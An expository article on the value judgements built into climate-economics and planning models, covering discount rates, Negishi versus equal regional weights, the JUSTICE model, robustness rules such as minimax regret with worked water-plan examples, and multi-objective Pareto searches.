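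Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that these recommendations depend decisively on a discount rate near zero. That rate is ρ, the discount rate on utility; Stern's discount rate on money was 1.4 per cent. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) gives Nordhaus's ρ as 1.5 per cent. With an η of 2 and growth of 2 per cent, this gives a discount rate on money of 5.5 per cent. The version of RICE that Lang uses has an η of 1.5, so growth would have to be about 2.7 per cent to produce the same rate. After 100 years, a person's utility counts for 90 per cent of its full value at Stern's ρ, but only 23 per cent at Nordhaus's.

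Nordhaus holds that analysts can observe r in markets, where he found real returns on investment of around 6 per cent. Even a market rate of 4 per cent would fit Stern's growth rate only with a ρ of 2.7 per cent or an η of 3. Part of the argument is that a government that spends money on emissions cuts returning 1.4 per cent, when it could earn 6 per cent elsewhere, may leave future people poorer than it needed to. But this works only if somebody actually invests the money and passes the proceeds on to the people whom warming harms.

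Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, answers that standard discounting overlooks problems with market information and pays too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage matters because growth (g) is an input to the Ramsey formula, and severe warming could slow or reverse growth. If people in 2125 were poorer than people today, g would be negative and the formula would give their losses extra weight. Market interest rates mostly reflect how living people trade their own present against their own near future. People not yet born don't lend or borrow, so a market rate can show what an investment might earn, but not how much those people should count.

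Someone who agrees with Stern that all generations matter equally could still reject his discount rate, because the rest of his formula is also open to dispute. In 1977, Stern estimated that British income tax implied an η of 1.97, assuming the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. Putting that figure into the Review's formula raises the discount rate to about 2.7 per cent and cuts the value of the $1 million flood to about $72,000.

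A tool can also settle the dispute by averaging, but the result depends on what it averages. If an analyst gives Stern's rate and 5.5 per cent equal chances of being right, averaging the rates values the flood at about $34,000 today, while averaging the two present values gives about $127,000. Martin Weitzman proposed the second method in 1998. Its effective rate falls over time toward the lowest rate in the mix. Christian Gollier later showed that averaging values at the future date instead makes the effective rate rise toward the highest. Most economists who have worked on the puzzle now accept something close to Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons. A planner could also leave the rate undecided and pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the disputed rates.

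### A dollar in a poorer country

The basic Ramsey formula treats each generation as one average person. If people are richer on average in 2125, the formula discounts everyone's losses at the same rate, including those of a farmer in a country that stayed poor. A model with separate regions can avoid this, but its modellers then have to choose a welfare weight for each region.

Suppose one person has $40,000 a year, another has $2,000, and utility is logarithmic (η = 1). An extra dollar adds 1/40,000 of a unit of utility for the first person and 1/2,000 for the second. If both have the same welfare weight, a dollar lost by the poorer person counts 20 times as much as a dollar lost by the richer one. A model with equal weights and no other restrictions would therefore keep moving money from the richer person to the poorer one until their incomes matched.

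Nordhaus and Zili Yang, who introduced RICE in 1996, considered transfers on that scale politically unrealistic. They used weights based on a 1960 theorem by the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved that the right set of weights makes the welfare-maximising solution match the outcome of a competitive market. Each person's Negishi weight is one divided by the value of an extra dollar to that person. In the example, the weights are 40,000 and 2,000, so a dollar counts as 1 whether the richer person loses it (40,000 × 1/40,000) or the poorer person does (2,000 × 1/2,000). Moving a dollar between them no longer changes the score, so maximising the score no longer requires transfers.

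The weights also make a single worldwide carbon price the best solution, as Nordhaus and Yang wanted, so each cut takes place wherever it costs least in money. Other well-known models, including MERGE, REMIND and WITCH, use Negishi weights too. In Lang's runs of RICE, the weight on welfare in the United States in 2025 is roughly 70 times the weight on welfare in Africa.

Critics most often object that such a model treats human welfare as more valuable in rich countries. Lang also describes an inconsistency that Elizabeth Stanton pointed out. These models give a dollar less weight if it belongs to a richer generation, which is the reason for the term ηg, but the Negishi weights cancel that effect between regions. A modeller who discounts our descendants' losses because they'll be rich, but doesn't discount Americans' losses even though they are rich now, needs a reason for the difference.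 Avoiding unrealistic transfers isn't a sufficient reason, because a modeller can keep the weights equal and forbid transfers in a separate line of code, where readers can see the restriction.

### What equal weights change

Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and then with equal weights, ruling out transfers between regions in both cases. He ran the equally weighted version twice, once with a single global carbon price and once with a different price for each region. The prices below are for 2025, per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 2022 dollars.

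| | Price at ρ = 1.5% | Price at ρ = 0.1% | Peak warming at ρ = 1.5% | Peak warming at ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | $100 | 3.00°C | 1.84°C |
| Equal weights, one price | $29 | $121 | 2.93°C | 1.73°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 to $338 | $23 to over $638 | 2.60°C | 1.59°C |

With Nordhaus's value of ρ, equal weights raise the uniform price by about 15 per cent. When prices may differ by region, total emissions are 21 per cent lower than under Negishi weights. The price is then $338 in the United States, $199 in the European Union, $32 in China, $10 in India and $5 in Africa. Emissions rise in the three poorest regions, but extra cuts elsewhere more than offset this. These price differences could push polluting industries toward countries with low prices, so Lang suggests charges on imports and binding emissions limits.

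Changing ρ moves the uniform price much more than changing the weights does, from $25 to $100 under Negishi weights. That may be why economists have argued much more about how to weigh generations than about how to weigh regions. But regional weights matter too, because they determine who pays and can change the price from $25 to $338 for Americans, or from $25 to $5 for Africans.

It might seem obvious that caring more about poor countries leads to stricter climate policy, since warming hurts them most. But equal weights increase the importance of everything that happens to poor people, including what they pay to cut emissions. The extra weight on damage pushes a uniform carbon price up, while the extra weight on costs pushes it down. In a simple model with a rich North and a poor South, Lang proves that the uniform price is higher under equal weights exactly when

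D′(South) ÷ D′(North) > C″(North) ÷ C″(South)

D′ is the damage that a region avoids when the world cuts one more tonne. C″ measures how steeply the cost of cutting each further tonne rises. A region where costs rise steeply makes few extra cuts when the price goes up, so it bears little of the added expense. The price should therefore be higher if the South suffers more from warming and the North does most of the extra cutting.

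In Lang's illustration, the North is 3.2 times as rich per person, the South has 3.7 times as many people, and costs rise equally steeply relative to the size of each economy. If warming also does the same damage relative to each economy, the two sets of weights give the same price. Equal weights raise the price by 16 per cent if the South suffers twice as much, and lower it by 17 per cent if it suffers half as much. Growth in the South also matters, because countries pay for cuts now and avoid damage later. Fast population growth there strengthens the case for a higher price, since more people will suffer the damage. Fast income growth usually weakens it, since those people will be richer.

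In RICE, the result depends largely on Africa, which has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. If each region could set the worldwide price to suit itself, Africa would choose $64, the United States $30 and Russia $7. Lang shows that, under certain simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights combine such preferences by "one dollar, one vote", while equal weights come close to "one person, one vote". When he gave Africa the same temperature damage function as the United States, peak warming under a uniform price returned to 3.00°C, the same as under Negishi weights. The 15 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on one model's damage estimate for one region. The finding of higher prices for rich countries is more robust, because equal weights imply them whenever incomes differ and transfers are impossible.

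### A description that people read as advice

Defenders of Negishi weights say that critics misunderstand what the weights are for. The model can be read descriptively (economists say "positively"), as a simulation of how competitive markets would behave if emissions carried the right price, or normatively, as a way to identify the policy that would be best for people. Nordhaus wrote in 2013 that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling normative force. He and Paul Sztorc also denied that their solution shows a world planner allocating resources in the best way. He defends market discount rates in a similar way, in both cases taking the numbers from observed behaviour and leaving ethics to others.

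This position is coherent for someone who wants to predict what markets would do, but it is harder to maintain once the output is a recommended carbon price. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the US government has used DICE, the single-region model from which RICE descends, to calculate the social cost of carbon, a dollar value for the benefit of cutting emissions. DICE needs a discount rate, though not regional weights. An official who uses its estimate to justify a regulation is treating the model's output as a recommendation. Lang observes that anyone who bases a recommendation on market-based weights needs an ethical argument for them. Modellers often introduce Negishi weights as a technical step, if they mention them at all, so readers may not realise that this argument is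 missing.

The efficient amount of emissions cuts depends on who has the money, because richer people will generally pay more to avoid damage. The Negishi solution gives an efficient amount only if no transfers take place, so a government can't adopt it first and use transfers to make the outcome fairer afterwards. This counts against another defence of the solution, which leaves fairness to transfers between governments, as modellers do when they defend the IPCC's pathways.

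Modellers who use equal weights also have to defend that choice. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that economists have had to conjecture what society values, and he worries that their welfare functions are often remote from what people want. Most of these functions assume that individuals care only about their own consumption, although experiments show that many also care about how others fare. Lang can cite some public support for his approach, since governments agreed in the UN climate convention that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". That principle supports asking more of rich countries, but it doesn't imply that modellers should count every person's utility equally.

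### JUSTICE and the plans behind a score

JUSTICE, a model from Delft University of Technology, keeps some of these judgements separate. In the 2025 version described by Biswas and colleagues, 12 software agents each represent one region. In every year of a simulation that runs from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses how much to cut emissions and how much to save. The agents learn by trial and error to improve two objectives, world economic output and global temperature. The researchers repeated the training with 100 different weightings of these objectives and kept 22 plans that no other plan beat on both.

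For comparison, they ran RICE50+, a newer relative of RICE with 57 regions and a single welfare score. It produced one plan, roughly in the middle of the range that JUSTICE found. The researchers then measured how unequally each plan divides emissions between regions, using the Gini index, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (greatest inequality). Under the RICE50+ plan, the index rises sharply to about 0.5 by 2100. A compromise plan from JUSTICE did slightly better than RICE50+ on both objectives and had a lower average index. A plan that put the climate first was more unequal than the compromise, possibly because it held back emissions in developing countries that still needed to grow. Total welfare or temperature alone would not have shown these differences.

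The comparison has weaknesses. The two models differ in how they represent the climate as well as in their weighting. The index treats each region as one unit, whatever its population, and equal emissions are not the same as equal welfare. All 12 agents also pursue the same global objectives, while real governments look after their own countries. More importantly, JUSTICE measures output by adding up dollars across regions. Separating output from temperature exposed one value judgement, but the output figure still contains another, because a dollar in Africa counts the same as a dollar in the United States, as it does under Negishi weights.

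Later work on JUSTICE varies the definition of fairness. Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026), in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, compared a utilitarian version, which adds up welfare, with a prioritarian one, which gives extra weight to the worse off. The utilitarian version spread emissions cuts fairly evenly between regions, while the prioritarian version assigned more to developed regions and cut emissions more deeply overall. Value choices explained over half of the variation in global emissions cuts by 2050. Assumptions about society and the economy came next, and uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions mattered least. The share explained by values depends on the range of values and assumptions tested, but the result suggests that better climate science alone would not make the recommendations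 agree.

The utilitarian result seems odd given Lang's, where equal weights put far higher prices on rich regions. The published JUSTICE equations suggest a reason. JUSTICE's utilitarian score averages consumption across the world's people before applying the utility curve, which flattens as consumption rises, so a lost dollar counts the same whoever loses it. Lang applies the curve to each region before adding. Both scores are called "utilitarian", so a reader needs the formula to know how a model weights losses to the poor.

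The Delft group also picked pairs of plans, one utilitarian and one prioritarian, that scored almost the same on a given objective. For the pair that did best on temperature, a table of temperature scores alone would not have shown how differently the plans divided the burden for 2050. The utilitarian plan placed most of it on sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia and little or none on Russia, while the prioritarian plan moved it to the United States, Canada, Russia and Europe.

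In *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026) argue that separating values from facts in this way helps negotiators find out what they disagree about, and therefore whether they need more research or a debate about fairness.

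## Rules that rank plans across futures

Simulating every plan in every future produces a large grid of scores, and the best plan is obvious only if it scores highest in every future. Most tools reduce the grid with a robustness rule, a formula that combines a plan's results across many futures into one score. Several rules are in common use, and they can rank different plans first even when the grid is the same. Whoever picks the rule, even just by keeping the software's default, makes part of the decision.

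### Four formulas

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) divides each of these rules into three steps. An analyst transforms each result (or leaves it unchanged), selects the futures to count, and combines the results from those futures into one number. In the table, f(x, s) is the score of plan x in future s, higher scores are better, and n is the number of futures.

| Rule | Transform | Select | Combine | Plan x's score |
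|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Nothing | All futures | Mean | (1/n) × sum of f(x, s) over all s; highest wins |
| Maximin | Nothing | The plan's worst future | Nothing to combine | Minimum of f(x, s) over all s; highest wins |
| Minimax regret | Regret: r(x, s) = best score of any listed plan in s, minus f(x, s) | The future with the plan's largest regret | Nothing to combine | Maximum of r(x, s) over all s; lowest wins |
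| Satisficing | 1 if f(x, s) reaches a goal g, otherwise 0 | All futures | Mean | Share of futures in which f(x, s) ≥ g; highest wins |

The dam managers who always picked the plan with the smallest worst loss were using maximin, with losses in place of scores.

### Four plans in four futures

Suppose a dry region has four water plans to choose from. Each score is the percentage of the region's water needs that a plan meets, and future 4 is the driest.

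| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Average | Worst | Futures at 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 38 | 35 | 38.25 | 35 | 0 of 4 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 51.25 | 20 | 2 of 4 |
| D | 55 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 43.75 | 10 | 3 of 4 |

To find the regrets, the analyst subtracts each score from the best score in its column. The best scores are 100, 90, 55 and 35.

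| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 17 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 25 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| D | 45 | 35 | 0 | 25 | 45 |

Plan A ranks first under the average, B under maximin, C under minimax regret, and D under satisficing with a goal of 50. An official who already prefers any of the four plans can therefore find a respectable rule to justify it.

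Small changes to the set-up also change the winner. If the satisficing goal drops from 50 to 35, plan B meets it in all four futures and wins. If the analysts leave out future 4, the maximin choice changes from B to D, whose worst score is then 55. The average depends on how many similar futures the ensemble contains, which matters for an ensemble as uneven as the IPCC's. With four copies of future 4 instead of one, C has the highest average, and with five, B does. The copies don't affect maximin or minimax regret.

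Deleting plan B, which the regret rule had ranked last, switches the rule's choice from C to A, even though the scores of A and C stay the same. Without B, the best score in future 4 falls from 35 to 20, so A's regret there falls from 30 to 15. A now has the smallest maximum regret, 15 against 25 for C.

### What each rule asks people to accept

People who use the average accept that a gain in one future makes up for an equal loss in another. Under plan A, the region has all the water it needs in future 1 and almost none in future 4. A national government with many such regions might reason this way if gains in some regions tend to offset losses in others, but a resident of one region can't, because only one of the futures will happen there. Averaging with equal weights also treats each of the four futures as having a 25 per cent chance, even when the analyst says that nobody knows the probabilities.

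Maximin suits people who would find the worst case intolerable and will give up a lot to make it less bad. In the driest future, plan B meets 30 points more of the region's needs than plan A, but in the wettest it meets 60 points less. Farmers who could have planted crops with that water will object, especially if they think future 4 is close to impossible, because the rule doesn't account for how likely each future is. Maximin also doesn't necessarily protect the worst-off people, because the score in the worst future may still be an average over rich and poor households.

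Minimax regret may appeal to officials who expect a public inquiry, because it limits how much better any other plan could turn out to have been. But someone short of water cares more about how much water they have than about what another plan would have given them. Plan C meets 75 per cent of needs in future 1, where the best plan meets 100, and 20 per cent in future 4, where the best plan meets 35. The first loss is larger under minimax regret, at 25 points against 15, though the second would probably do far more harm.

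Satisficing sets a level that counts as enough and takes no account of how far a result is from it. Plan D meets only 10 per cent of needs in future 4, but this counts as one failure, no worse than meeting 49 per cent. People who would have to live through that future would have an obvious reason to object. Others may think the level itself is too high or too low, and someone has to choose it, as planners on the Colorado River have had to do.

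The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that lets the user choose how cautious to be by setting a weight, w. A plan's score is w × its worst result + (1 − w) × its best result, where w is between 0 and 1. In the example, A wins if w is below 0.625, C wins between 0.625 and 0.7, and B wins above 0.7. The rule makes the value judgement visible, but few people could say whether their own w is nearer 0.6 or 0.7.

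McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the rule to the problem. They argue that satisficing suits a city that must not run out of water, while regret suits planners worried about building expensive infrastructure that turns out not to be needed. They would use a more cautious rule where failure does more damage, but say the choice also depends on the decision maker's values. In public planning, the decision maker usually chooses on behalf of others, who may be more or less cautious.

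### How often the rules disagree

McPhail and colleagues compared ten rules, not including satisficing, in three case studies. The first covered the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans and 125 futures. The second covered releases from Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 futures. The third covered the Waas, an invented river based on a Dutch branch of the Rhine, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures. Across all pairs of plans, they counted how often two rules put the pair in the same order.

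| Objective | Average and maximin | Average and minimax regret | Maximin and minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 41% | 95% | 46% |
| Lake Como, flooding | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Lake Como, irrigation | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Waas, flood damage | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Waas, casualties | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The rules mostly agree outside Adelaide, and the low agreement figures for Adelaide are partly due to ties. Many of the Adelaide plans never meet demand in their worst future, so maximin scores them all zero while the other rules give them different scores. If one plan beats another in every future, none of the four rules in the worked example will rank it lower, so these rules can put two plans in opposite orders only when the better plan changes from one future to the next. Less familiar rules disagree much more. In Adelaide, a rule that measures how tightly results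 cluster agreed with the average on only 9 per cent of pairs.

The high percentages measure how often two rules put a pair of plans in the same order, so the rules can still recommend different plans. In the worked example, the average and minimax regret agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 per cent, but pick different plans. Adelaide's 72 plans make 2,556 pairs, so 95 per cent agreement leaves about 130 pairs in dispute. If one of those pairs is the top two plans, the recommendation changes.

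An analyst can run several rules and show where their rankings differ. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) recommend this in *How robust is a robust policy?*, after designing a policy for the European energy transition under five different rules. They found it especially useful to report average performance and its spread separately, so that people can see how much average performance they would give up for a smaller spread. This takes longer to read than a single score, but it lets readers decide the trade-off themselves.

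### Plans that nobody intends to build

The switch from C to A after plan B is removed violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in decision theory that adding or removing an option should not change the choice unless the added option wins or the removed one was the winner. Anderson and Zachary (2022) prove in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that minimax regret can fail this condition badly. If a plan is the sole best in even one future, adding a new option with suitable results can make that plan the overall winner.

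Suppose the backers of plan D add a plan E that meets all the region's needs in future 3 and none in the others. The best score in future 3 rises from 55 to 100, so every existing plan's regret there rises by 45. The largest regrets become 55 for A, 62 for B, 60 for C and 45 for D, so the regret rule now picks D. Nobody would build plan E, whose largest regret is 100. The average, maximin and satisficing rules still pick the same plans.

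Anderson and Zachary show that the problem persists when a planner chooses a set of projects whose costs simply add up. In one of their examples, the rule selects only project Y from a list of X, Y and Z, but selects both X and Y when Z is removed. A firm could therefore get a rival's project rejected by entering one that it doesn't expect to win. Their examples are mathematical, and they don't report any firm doing this. But this form of agenda control would be hard to detect, because the decoy would look like any other losing bid.

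The fault is hard to repair. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that meets the independence condition amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, but planners usually choose minimax regret because they have no probabilities they trust. Measuring regret from the median result in each future, instead of the best one, is a partial remedy because it makes an extreme decoy less effective. In the worked example, this version also picks C, and deleting plan B leaves A and C tied instead of clearly switching the choice.

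Defenders of minimax regret can reply that dependence on the list of plans is part of what regret means, since a missed opportunity matters only if it existed. The economist Jörg Stoye has derived the rule from eight axioms that replace full independence from the list with weaker conditions. The defence is fair when the list contains everything people could really do, but it works less well when the bidders write the list.

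### Two futures out of nineteen

Minimax rules don't require planners to assign probabilities, but their results depend heavily on a few extreme futures. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a plan consists of n continuously variable settings, and costs meet regularity conditions, at most n + 1 futures determine the answer. With one setting, at most two futures matter, however many the analysts simulate. Choices between whole projects can depend on more futures. In one example with three projects and five futures, dropping any one future changes the selection.

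Britain has used such a rule to decide how much generating capacity to pay for. Each year the operator of the electricity system recommends an amount to secure through auctions, using minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". In the 2015 calculation the cost of securing x megawatts in a given future was

cost = £17,000 × expected unserved energy in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × x

The first term is the cost of blackouts and the second is the cost of power stations, so the £17,000 figure depends on a judgement about how bad it is to lose power. The operator considered five main futures and 14 variations, such as a colder winter. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme variations, one in each direction, determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 futures, including all five main ones, could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more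 extreme than those two.

Someone who saw 19 futures listed would probably assume that the recommendation reflected all of them. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners largely avoid the problem of choosing probabilities but face the problem of choosing the extreme cases instead. They suggest a compromise in which planners group extreme futures around core ones and state only that each extreme is less likely than its core. The rule then guards against the worst set of probabilities that fits those statements, and more futures influence the result.

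After seeing this analysis, the operator studied its variations in detail, and its 2017 recommendation held up. The operator still used least worst regret in 2026 but for the second year added a "risk premium" to the result, according to the *2026 Report* (2026) of the Panel of Technical Experts, which reviews the calculation for the government. The panel supported this ad hoc addition and explained that the calculation now includes fewer variations and scenarios. The premium keeps reliability in line with the previous year's recommendation, so people are now correcting by hand for a change in the list of futures.

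Ministers also make the final decision. In a February letter from the British energy department (DESNZ, 2026), the minister accepted the operator's proposed increase to one auction target. The minister set another at 39.4 gigawatts after considering the operator's advice and "wider factors". This is ordinary decision support, although the discussion starts from a number that may come from two futures.

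Planners have good reason to prefer regret to maximin here. A future in which Britain converts its homes to hydrogen heating might be expensive whichever power stations are built. Maximin could then rank the plans by their costs in that future alone, even if those costs barely differ. Regret subtracts the shared cost and measures only the difference that the plan makes.

### Regret across 100 climate models

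Climate economists use the same rule when they can't agree on a model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) combines five socioeconomic storylines, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming into 100 integrated assessment models. For each model, it computes the emissions path with the highest expected welfare. It then tests every path in every model, for 10,000 results, and looks for the path with the smallest maximum regret.

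That path reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidates reach zero later, and 30 per cent not until after 2100. Peak warming averages 2.2°C under the chosen path and never exceeds 2.6°C in any of the 100 models, while peaks across all 10,000 results go as high as 5°C. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model equal weight and maximised average welfare, the resulting path reached zero nearly thirty years later.

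The date is early because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases combine high emissions with a damage estimate in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists dispute that estimate, but the rule ignores probabilities, so the estimate affects the result just as much whether its chance of being right is 50 per cent or 2 per cent.

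The candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, which Rennels and colleagues take as a sign that the finding doesn't depend on the exact form of regret. But averaging regrets over equally weighted futures ranks plans the same way as averaging their scores, because every plan's regret in a given future is measured against the same best score. The path with the lowest average regret should therefore also have the highest average welfare, if both are chosen from the same list. But the highest-welfare path came from a separate calculation and was not one of the 100 candidates, so some of the thirty-year gap may come from the list of candidates rather than from aversion to regret.

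Each of the 100 candidates is the best path for one of the models. A list built this way is safe from decoys, because it already contains the best achievable result for every future, which no added plan can raise. But it omits compromises that aren't the best in any single future, such as plan C or the half-full reservoir. It would include only A, B and D of the four water plans, and minimax regret would then pick A.

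All 100 models use a pure time preference of 0.5 per cent a year and an η of 1 in the Ramsey formula. Rennels and colleagues reran the analysis with a higher discount rate and still found that the rule favours early cuts. They kept the discount rate separate from the uncertainties that the rule has to handle, whereas an earlier study included it.

### Treating a moral dispute as an unknown fact

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, to create 42 possible worlds. They compared the best policy for each world, along with a policy of doing nothing. They repeated the analysis for nine combinations of cost and damage estimates, and each time the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a 2 per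 cent rate. In seven of the nine, that policy kept warming below 2°C even under the most sensitive climate model.

DeCanio and colleagues acknowledge that it is unusual to put factual and moral disagreements into one calculation. The dispute over discount rates is partly about facts, such as future growth, but they call the moral part "beyond the reach of science". They offer two defences of the approach. First, a planner who wants to follow the public's values may not know what those values are, which is an ordinary gap in knowledge. Second, if people know their values and disagree, minimax regret limits how far the policy can fall short by anyone's standard, so people with incompatible views might all accept it. They compare this to John Rawls's idea of choosing social rules without knowing one's own place in society, but note that Rawls was addressing a different problem and proposed a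 different rule.

The first defence works where its premise holds, and a survey could narrow the gap. The second changes what regret measures. If planners are unsure how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, regret measures the loss from guessing wrong about a fact. In a dispute over how much people not yet born should count, it measures how much one group of living people has to concede to another. Minimax regret then becomes a rule for compromise, and it may be a good one, but people who are bargaining normally get to agree to the rule they use.

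The rule also gives the most influence to the view under which the most is at stake, which here is the one with the lowest discount rate. In the central case, regrets are percentages of the discounted value of all future world output. A policy designed for a 1 per cent rate has a regret of no more than about 0.5 per cent in any of the 42 worlds. One designed for 7 per cent can have a regret of 5 to 13 per cent, because later damage counts for much more at a low rate. Leaving out the six worlds with a 7 per cent rate would not have changed any policy's largest regret, but without the six worlds at 1 per cent, the rule would have chosen a policy designed for 3 per cent instead of 2.

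This is the same problem as in the British electricity case, but with moral views instead of winters. Engineers can at least use weather records to argue about whether an extreme winter belongs on the list. DeCanio and colleagues took their range of discount rates from the economic literature and started at 1 per cent because their equations have no solution at zero. This excludes the view of someone who thinks that all generations matter equally and that growth will stop, and who would therefore want a rate of zero. The rule also does not depend on how many people hold each view.

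The arithmetic can be applied to moral disagreement, but the single policy it selects rests on a compromise that nobody has agreed to. DeCanio and colleagues suggest also using the same numbers to show people with different values how each policy would turn out from their own perspective. In the central case, someone who favours a 1 per cent rate would see a regret of up to 0.27 per cent under the chosen policy, and someone who favours 7 per cent would see up to about 0.2 per cent. They could then argue about whether that split is fair.

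## Offering a set of plans and asking people for their preferences

Analysts can score plans separately on cost, deaths and other objectives instead of combining these into one score. They can then discard only the plans that another plan beats on every objective, and let people choose from the rest. This lets people decide how much a life or a wetland is worth while comparing actual plans. But somebody still has to decide what to measure and which plans to offer.

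### Which plans survive

Suppose a valley has three possible flood plans, with costs in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Cost | Expected deaths | Wetland lost (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 60 |
| Q | 12 | 2 | 50 |
| R | 13 | 3 | 0 |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. On cost and deaths alone, Q dominates R, because it is 1 million cheaper and leads to one fewer death. P and Q don't dominate each other, since P is cheaper and Q is safer. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other listed plan dominates it, so a filter that keeps only the Pareto-optimal plans on cost and deaths keeps P and Q and deletes R.

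Anyone who cares only about money and lives would agree with that deletion, however they weigh one against the other. If the wetland counts too, R belongs in the set because it is the only plan that spares the wetland. People might still reject R. If they would pay $10 million to prevent a death, they should prefer Q unless they value a hectare of wetland at more than $220,000. But if the analysts never measured the wetland, officials see only P and Q and have no reason to ask how much the wetland is worth to them. Apart from ties, dropping an objective can only remove plans from the set, and it removes those whose main advantage was on that objective.

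The same filter can work across futures. *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (Shavazipour and Stewart, 2023) treats each objective in each scenario as a separate objective, so a plan drops out only if another does at least as well on all of them. All three reservoir plans at the imaginary dam pass this test, including the half-full one, which isn't the best plan in any winter. But with five objectives and 500 futures, each plan has 2,500 scores, and almost any plan will beat almost any other on at least one of them. Analysts can shorten the list by first applying a robustness rule to each objective, such as average cost and worst-case deaths, though the plans that survive then depend on that rule.

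### How the search works

A real problem can have far more possible plans than a computer could simulate. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to help people use searches through possible plans, gives the example of four reservoirs on the Nile, in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. A plan sets each reservoir's monthly release for 20 years, which makes 960 numbers. The objectives include water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and hydropower in Egypt and Ethiopia.

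Many searches of this kind imitate evolution:

1. The program creates a first batch of plans, often at random.
2. It simulates each plan and records a score on every objective.
3. It compares the plans and keeps mainly those that no other plan dominates.
4. It makes new plans by mixing the settings of the survivors and changing a few at random.
5. It repeats the simulation and comparison until new batches stop improving the set.

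The result is an approximation, because the program tries only a tiny fraction of the possible plans. Some programs also need a setting for the smallest difference that counts. If that difference is one death, the program may treat two plans that differ by half a death as equally safe and keep only one of them.

Researchers call a search "many-objective" when it has at least four objectives, and it can produce a large set of plans. If 1,000 plans had independent random scores, about 7 of them would be Pareto-optimal on two objectives and about 157 on five. Osika and colleagues also say a typical set for five objectives has hundreds of plans. Analysts could shorten the list by merging objectives, but adding Egypt's and Sudan's shortages together would hide which country went short.

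### Before, during or after the search

People can state their preferences at three points.

| When | What people have to do | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Give every objective a weight or a target | Plans that other weights or targets would have produced |
| During the search | Judge a few plans at a time, over several rounds | Plans in directions that their early answers closed off |
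| After the search | Compare dozens or hundreds of finished plans | Plans that the filter deleted, and effects that nobody measured |

Weights are the simplest for the computer to use. If preventing a death is worth w million dollars, P scores 10 + 4w and Q scores 12 + 2w. Lower scores are better, so Q beats P if w is above 1. But a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a fourth plan, M, costs 11.2 million with 3.1 expected deaths. Neither P nor Q dominates M, but M never has the lowest score, because w would have to be above 1.33 for M to beat P and below 0.73 for it to beat Q. Osika and colleagues add that analysts have to rebuild a combined score whenever an objective changes, and that someone who sees only the total learns little about the plan.

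Targets avoid the problem with M. In the reference point method, which Shavazipour and Stewart use, people name the result they would like on each objective, and the computer looks for the plan with the smallest value of

the largest, over all objectives i, of ω(i) × (f(i) − g(i))

Here f(i) is the plan's result on objective i, g(i) is the target, and ω(i) is the importance of missing it. A tiny extra term ensures that the winner is Pareto-optimal. Someone still has to choose the ω values, and setting both to 1 treats overspending by a million dollars as being as bad as one more death. With those values and targets of 11 million dollars and 3 deaths, the largest miss is 1 for P, 1 for Q and 0.2 for M, so M wins.

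Weights and targets both require people to know what they want before they know what is possible. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often work out their preferences as they choose. This favours asking after the search, when people can see the trade-offs, but Osika and colleagues also warn that comparing plans on even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. Better displays only partly solve this, so analysts usually have to shorten the list. If they show only the best plan for each objective, people see just the extremes, and a town that wants moderate cost and moderate safety may not want any of them.

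Researchers in Finnish forest management and other fields have tried working in rounds as a compromise. People look at a few plans and say what they would like to improve, and the computer searches for plans that are better in those respects. This probably suits the way people form preferences better than the alternatives do. But it takes more of their time, and two groups with the same values might finish with different plans because they started from different ones.

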